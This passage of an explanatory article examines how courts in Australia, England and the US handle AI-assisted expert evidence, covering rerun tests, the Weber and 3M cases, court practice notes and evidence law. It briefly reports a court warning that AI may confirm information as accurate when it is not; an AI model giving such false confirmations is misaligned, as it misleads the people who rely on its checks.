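Rerunning the question is the best of the substitutes for cross-examination, and in one respect it is better than cross-examination itself. The builder could ask about trees planted one year before the first crack, then two years, then three, and find the point at which the system stops attributing the crack to the footings. Each run can start afresh, whereas an engineer asked the same series of questions would see where the barrister was heading and try to stay consistent.

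The court could also repeat the identical question to see whether the answer is stable. If the system names the footings as the cause in all 20 runs, the court can be about 95% confident that it would name a different cause in fewer than 14% of runs. This test is useful but limited, because a system that relies on the wrong study of clay every time can also give a stable answer.

Suppliers often replace their models, and an appeal may come two years after the trial. The appeal judges won't be able to rerun the version used at trial unless the court has a contract that keeps it available, or uses a model it can store on its own computers.

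An expert's concessions under cross-examination are the hardest thing to replace, since a chatbot may concede a point only because the barrister pressed it hard enough. The court can correct the disputed fact and ask the question again from the start, instead of arguing with the chatbot about its first answer. That tests whether the answer depends on the fact, but it doesn't produce an admission that anyone has to stand by.

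### Two experts who used chatbots

In *Matter of Weber*, a family trust case in a New York Surrogate's Court, an expert used Microsoft Copilot to cross-check his calculation of the loss. When he testified, he couldn't recall what he had typed, identify the sources Copilot had used or explain how it reached its result. The judge tried rerunning a question through Copilot in 2024.

The court itself asked Copilot what US$250,000 invested in a particular fund at the end of 2004 would have been worth in January 2021. It asked three times and got $949,070.97, $948,209.63 and a little more than $951,000. The judge held that lawyers must disclose AI-generated evidence before they offer it, and that the court should hold a hearing on whether to admit it.

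The three figures differ by only about 0.3%, less than many honest experts' estimates would. The variation was still alarming, because the task was arithmetic on historical prices and a spreadsheet would have given the same answer every time. A current system would normally avoid this discrepancy by writing a short program to do the calculation. The missing record is a more lasting problem. The expert hadn't kept his prompt, so nobody could repeat what he had done, and the judge could only test a question the court wrote itself.

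In a more recent case, the prompts did become public. CBS News' *Use of AI backfires on an expert witness at trial* describes an expert in a multimillion-dollar lawsuit who used ChatGPT to help create his report. This is probably the case Koebler (2026) reported from court documents in *‘Show How 3M Is 0% at Fault’*. In 2020, leaking gas exploded at the Watson Grinding factory in Houston, killing three people and destroying about 200 homes. Homeowners sued 3M and others, saying 3M had failed to service the factory's gas detection system properly.

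3M's expert used ChatGPT to write significant parts of his report. The other side obtained the prompts, in which he asked for help to "create an exceptional expert witness report defending the standard of care at 3M". He also asked that the report "show how 3M is 0% at fault".

A barrister could cross-examine a partisan expert at length without getting an admission as plain as that. Experts don't usually write down that they are aiming for a particular answer, and a solicitor can hint at one over the telephone. But an expert who works with a chatbot has to type the aim, or something close to it, and the text may survive. The technology writer Gillmor (2026) says 3M's lawyers lost the case, though that doesn't establish that the prompts were the reason.

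The case reflects badly on human experts as well as on AI. The 3M report had a named author whom the other side could question, but he had still set out to reach the conclusion his client wanted.

### What Australian courts require now

Australian courts make their own rules on AI, so an expert's duties depend on which court hears the case. Several courts single out expert reports because, Kyrou explains, judges are less able to spot errors in a field they don't know than in a lawyer's submissions on facts and law, which they can check themselves. Errors are even harder to spot if the expert used a specialised program the judge has never seen.

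New South Wales has the strictest rules of the main Australian courts. The District Court of New South Wales' *Generative AI Practice Note* (2024) adopts the Supreme Court's practice note, SC Gen 23, which took effect in February 2025. An expert may not use generative AI to draft or prepare any part of a report without the court's permission. The application must identify the program and version, the proposed use, its benefit, and the documents the expert will give the program.

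An expert who gets leave to use AI must state which parts of the report drew on it. The expert must also attach a record of how the program was used, including details such as prompts and settings, unless the court decides that the record is unnecessary or would be too bulky. Possible uses include analysing sound or video, searching very large datasets and doing statistics.

Professional negligence claims and some workplace injury claims are exceptions, because the report comes so early that there may be no judge to ask. In those cases the party seeks leave to rely on the report at the first directions hearing. The note does not cover tools that only correct spelling, transcribe or translate.

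If the family with the cracked walls sued in New South Wales, their engineer would need the court's leave to have an AI system draft a summary of the research on gum trees. The solicitor's time applying for leave might easily cost more than the engineer saved. It's less clear whether the engineer could use AI just to find articles and then read them unaided, because the ban covers preparing "the content" of a report, and finding an article arguably isn't that.

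These rules may change. Chief Justice Bell announced a review in the Supreme Court of New South Wales' *Use of Generative AI* (2025), and the UNSW Centre for the Future of the Legal Profession's *GenAI use in litigation* (2026) lists the note as under review.

The Federal Court of Australia, where Lee sits, requires experts to disclose their use of generative AI rather than seek permission for it. Its *Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence Practice Note (GPN-AI)* (2026) requires an expert to disclose any use of generative AI to summarise or analyse information on which the opinion relies, and any other use that might reasonably affect whether the court admits the evidence or how it assesses that evidence. The disclosure goes at the start of the report and states, as concisely as possible, where and how the expert used AI.

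The Federal Court doesn't require experts to attach their prompts, though it expects them to be able to explain what they used and why. This is a much lighter burden than in New South Wales, and it reveals less. An expert could accurately write "I used ChatGPT to help analyse the maintenance records" without disclosing that they had asked for a finding of 0% fault. The other side would have to seek the prompts, or the judge would have to order the expert to produce them.

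Victoria relies mainly on people checking AI-produced content. In practice note SC GEN 25, issued on 14 May, the Supreme Court of Victoria (2026) calls for "particular caution" when anyone uses AI to help prepare an expert report. Anyone who files AI-produced content must verify it with "meaningful human control". They needn't declare in advance that they used AI, but must be ready to identify the AI-produced portions and explain how they checked them.

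The Victorian note also says that one AI tool cannot confirm what another has produced. The Federal Court similarly warns that AI may give "confirmation that information is accurate if asked, even when it is not". Both precautions are sensible for lawyers checking case citations. Applying the Victorian rule to an AI synthesis would be expensive, though, because the family would still need somebody who understands clay. They could use a second AI system to look for suspicious passages, but they couldn't treat its approval as verification.

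Two other rules make a person responsible in different ways. In Kyrou's tribunal, an expert must identify any AI-generated content and certify that they have personally checked all of it and are satisfied it is accurate and reliable. In Queensland criminal cases, the *Amended Supreme Court Practice Direction 14 of 2024* requires experts to disclose generative AI used to form or express their opinions.

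### What England is likely to require

England may end up close to the Federal Court's position. The Civil Justice Council, which advises on civil procedure in England and Wales, published its final report on AI and court documents on 29 October 2026. Local Government Lawyer's *Civil Justice Council calls for new practice direction on AI use* reports 15 recommendations. Under the proposals, experts would have to make a specific declaration if AI had generated or influenced the substance of their report. According to Legal Futures' *Witnesses of fact and experts "should have to declare AI use"* (2026), the declaration should contain enough detail for the court and opposing parties to test the evidence effectively.

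The council would require ordinary witnesses, unlike expert witnesses, to declare that AI had not generated or influenced the substance of their statements. This makes sense, because a witness to a car crash is supposed to supply a memory in their own words, and software can only interfere with that. An expert engineer's job is to analyse information, which a good tool may help with.

Carolino (2026), in *Report addresses AI use to prepare documents in UK civil proceedings*, reports that the council decided against the New South Wales approach of making parties apply for permission to use AI. The council's report isn't law, and the committee that writes the Civil Procedure Rules would have to amend them before it could take effect.

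In her speech on 6 November, Mrs Justice Joanna Smith, who helped lead the council's working group, urged experts to start disclosing their use of AI immediately. As So reports, she warned that they could otherwise face searching questions in cross-examination about tools that "directly or even indirectly generate or influence" their evidence. She expects the declaration may cover the expert's method and why AI was appropriate for it, and in exceptional cases the name of the tool. She also advised experts to tell their solicitors beforehand what they intend to do.

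Naming the tool only in exceptional cases does not seem enough. The financial tests showed that two leading models can have very different false-alarm rates, and nobody can rerun a question without knowing which model answered it. New South Wales, which also asks for the version number, has the better rule.

The word "influenced" will also cause arguments. Law360's *Lawyers Left Guessing On AI Influence In Witness Statements* reports that lawyers worry even routine preparation and research could count. An engineer who reads an AI summary of ten articles, then reads and cites only two of them, has surely let AI influence the report. If every expert has to disclose that, most reports will soon carry a standard paragraph that judges stop reading.

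At the previous year's conference, Mr Justice Waksman heard that a solicitor had insisted on giving an expert an AI-generated draft report. He called this "a gross breach of duty" by the solicitor, according to the Law Society Gazette.

| Court or body | Permission needed? | What an expert must disclose | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| New South Wales Supreme and District Courts | Yes | The parts that drew on AI, the program and version, and normally the prompts | In force, listed as under review |
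| Federal Court | No | Where and how AI was used, if it analysed material behind the opinion or could affect how the court treats the evidence | In force since April 2026 |
| Supreme Court of Victoria | No | Nothing automatically, but the expert must be able to identify AI content and explain the checks | In force since May 2026 |
| Administrative Review Tribunal | No | AI content and the application used, with a certificate of personal checking | In force |
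| England and Wales | No | AI that generated or influenced the substance, in enough detail to test | Recommended in October 2026 |

These rules cover only human experts who use AI. Under Lee's model, no expert would have adopted the AI's opinion, so a court would have to look to the law of evidence to decide how to treat it.

### Why evidence law accepts a photocopier more easily

Courts routinely rely on machines without questioning them. Under section 146 of the Evidence Act 1995, if a device or process ordinarily produces a certain outcome when properly used, the court presumes that it did so this time, unless someone offers evidence that raises a doubt. The Act gives the example of a photocopier. A party can rely on a photocopy without calling a technician to prove that the machine was working that day.

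Section 147 creates a similar presumption for machine-produced business records. If a garage's equipment automatically recorded gearbox temperatures in the car case, the owners could probably rely on those logs without calling whoever installed the sensors. But the presumption doesn't cover the contents of documents produced for a court case, so it doesn't apply to an AI synthesis commissioned for a trial.

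That leaves section 146, but it is hard to say what outcome an AI system "ordinarily produces". A photocopier produces copies, which anyone can compare with the originals. The family would have to say that the AI system ordinarily produces correct opinions about why walls crack, and they would need test results to support that. The builder could raise a doubt by asking the system the same question again and getting a different answer, as the judge did in *Weber*. The family would then have to prove that the system was reliable, perhaps by calling a computer scientist to give evidence instead of an engineer.

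Even if the presumption held, it would establish only that the machine had worked as intended. The opinion rule is a separate obstacle. If an AI system's conclusion about the footings counts as an opinion, the Act excludes it, and the exception in section 79 doesn't apply because it covers only the opinion of "a person".

If the opinion rule didn't apply to machines because only people hold opinions, a court would apply fewer conditions to a chatbot's view of the footings than to a professor's. It is hard to believe that Parliament intended this.

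The synthesis also raises a hearsay problem, because it would repeat what soil scientists wrote in their articles and the family would be asking the court to accept those articles as true. The system's own sentences may fall outside the hearsay rule, which concerns statements made by people outside court. A human engineer can draw on the field's literature in forming an opinion, but a summary submitted alone contains no engineer's opinion for the articles to support.

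If an engineer reads the synthesis and adopts it, most of these problems disappear, because the opinion is now the engineer's. But the engineer must have thought about it enough to make it their own. An engineer who merely passes on the system's answer hasn't based it on their own specialised knowledge, and the other side can object.

### The American proposal

The committee that drafts evidence rules for the US federal courts has proposed a rule for machine opinions. Rule 707 would apply when a party offers machine-generated evidence without an expert witness and the same evidence from a person would count as expert testimony. The judge could admit it only if it met the Rule 702 test for expert testimony, which requires that the evidence help the court, rest on sufficient facts, and come from a reliable method reliably applied to the case. Simple scientific instruments would be exempt.

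Under this rule, a party couldn't avoid the test for experts by not calling one. Published error rates would also have a clear legal use. In its draft notes, the committee suggests asking whether anyone has validated the system in circumstances like those of the case, so a general score on medical puzzles would be little help in a dispute about footings.

Rule 707 isn't in force. The committee published it for comment in August 2025, and the comment period closed in February 2026. The proposal then needs approval from further committees, the Judicial Conference and the Supreme Court, and Congress has seven months to block it. The rule therefore couldn't take effect before December 2027.

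A rule for AI evidence offered without an expert would also fail to cover the problems that have reached court so far. The experts in *Weber* and the 3M case were people who used chatbots, so the ordinary rules for experts would apply to them. The rule might also encourage more parties to offer such evidence.

Australia couldn't simply copy the rule, either. Section 79 contains no separate test of reliability, and the New South Wales Court of Criminal Appeal held in *R v Tang* (2006) that judges should not read one into it. If Australia adopted Rule 707 for machines alone, a party relying on an AI system would have to prove that its method was reliable, while a party calling an engineer would not. There is a case for that because nobody can cross-examine the system, but it would make the cheaper source of evidence harder to use.

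### What would have to change for Lee's model

Lee could try parts of his model without new legislation. Section 144 of the Evidence Act lets a judge rely on knowledge that isn't reasonably open to question and that anyone can verify in an authoritative document, as long as the parties get a fair chance to respond. The fact that clay shrinks as it dries should qualify. The judge would rely on a textbook that the AI system had only helped to find.

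Section 190 goes further in civil cases. The parties can agree to waive the opinion and hearsay rules, and the court can dispense with them over an objection if the matter isn't genuinely in dispute or if applying them would cause unnecessary expense or delay. This fits Lee's model quite well, since he would call experts only where a genuine controversy remained. A judge who used this power to admit a disputed AI opinion only because engineers are expensive would risk an appeal.

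Judges would also need clearer guidance on their own use of AI. Kyrou reports that the 2026 edition of the Australian chief justices' conduct guide says judges "must not use Generative AI for judicial decision-making" but allows "supportive uses", which it doesn't define. Summarising the literature on clay seems to be a supportive use, but if the summary also identifies the footings as the cause and the judge agrees because there is no other evidence, the system has come close to deciding the case. The chief justices would have to say whether a court-commissioned synthesis counts as a supportive use or as decision-making.

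The practice note GPN-AI governs people who appear before the Federal Court or file documents there, and it doesn't prohibit the court from running its own AI system. Kyrou quotes Chief Justice Debra Mortimer as saying the court was already investigating closed AI tools that could turn material from people without lawyers into coherent, chronological statements of their claims. For Lee's model, the court would need a new practice note on who words the questions, how the parties object, which records the court keeps and how long it keeps the same version of the model.

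In New South Wales, the Supreme Court would also have to make an exception to SC Gen 23 for a synthesis it had ordered itself. SC Gen 23 bars the use of generative AI to produce the content of material tendered in evidence, except for uses for which a court may give leave.

Parliament would probably have to amend the Evidence Act before a court could admit an AI's opinion on a question the parties really dispute. A new exception beside section 79 could admit the opinion if the court had commissioned it, the full log was available, independent tests had measured the system's errors on similar questions, and both sides could rerun the system. The exception should also let a party insist on a human expert where the answer could decide the case. Otherwise, a party who had found a serious fault in the system would gain little from the right to challenge it.

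The court could avoid most of these problems by using its existing power to appoint a referee, who would use AI and sign the report. The court would have to decide what the referee should disclose, and the New South Wales rule on prompts would be a good model.
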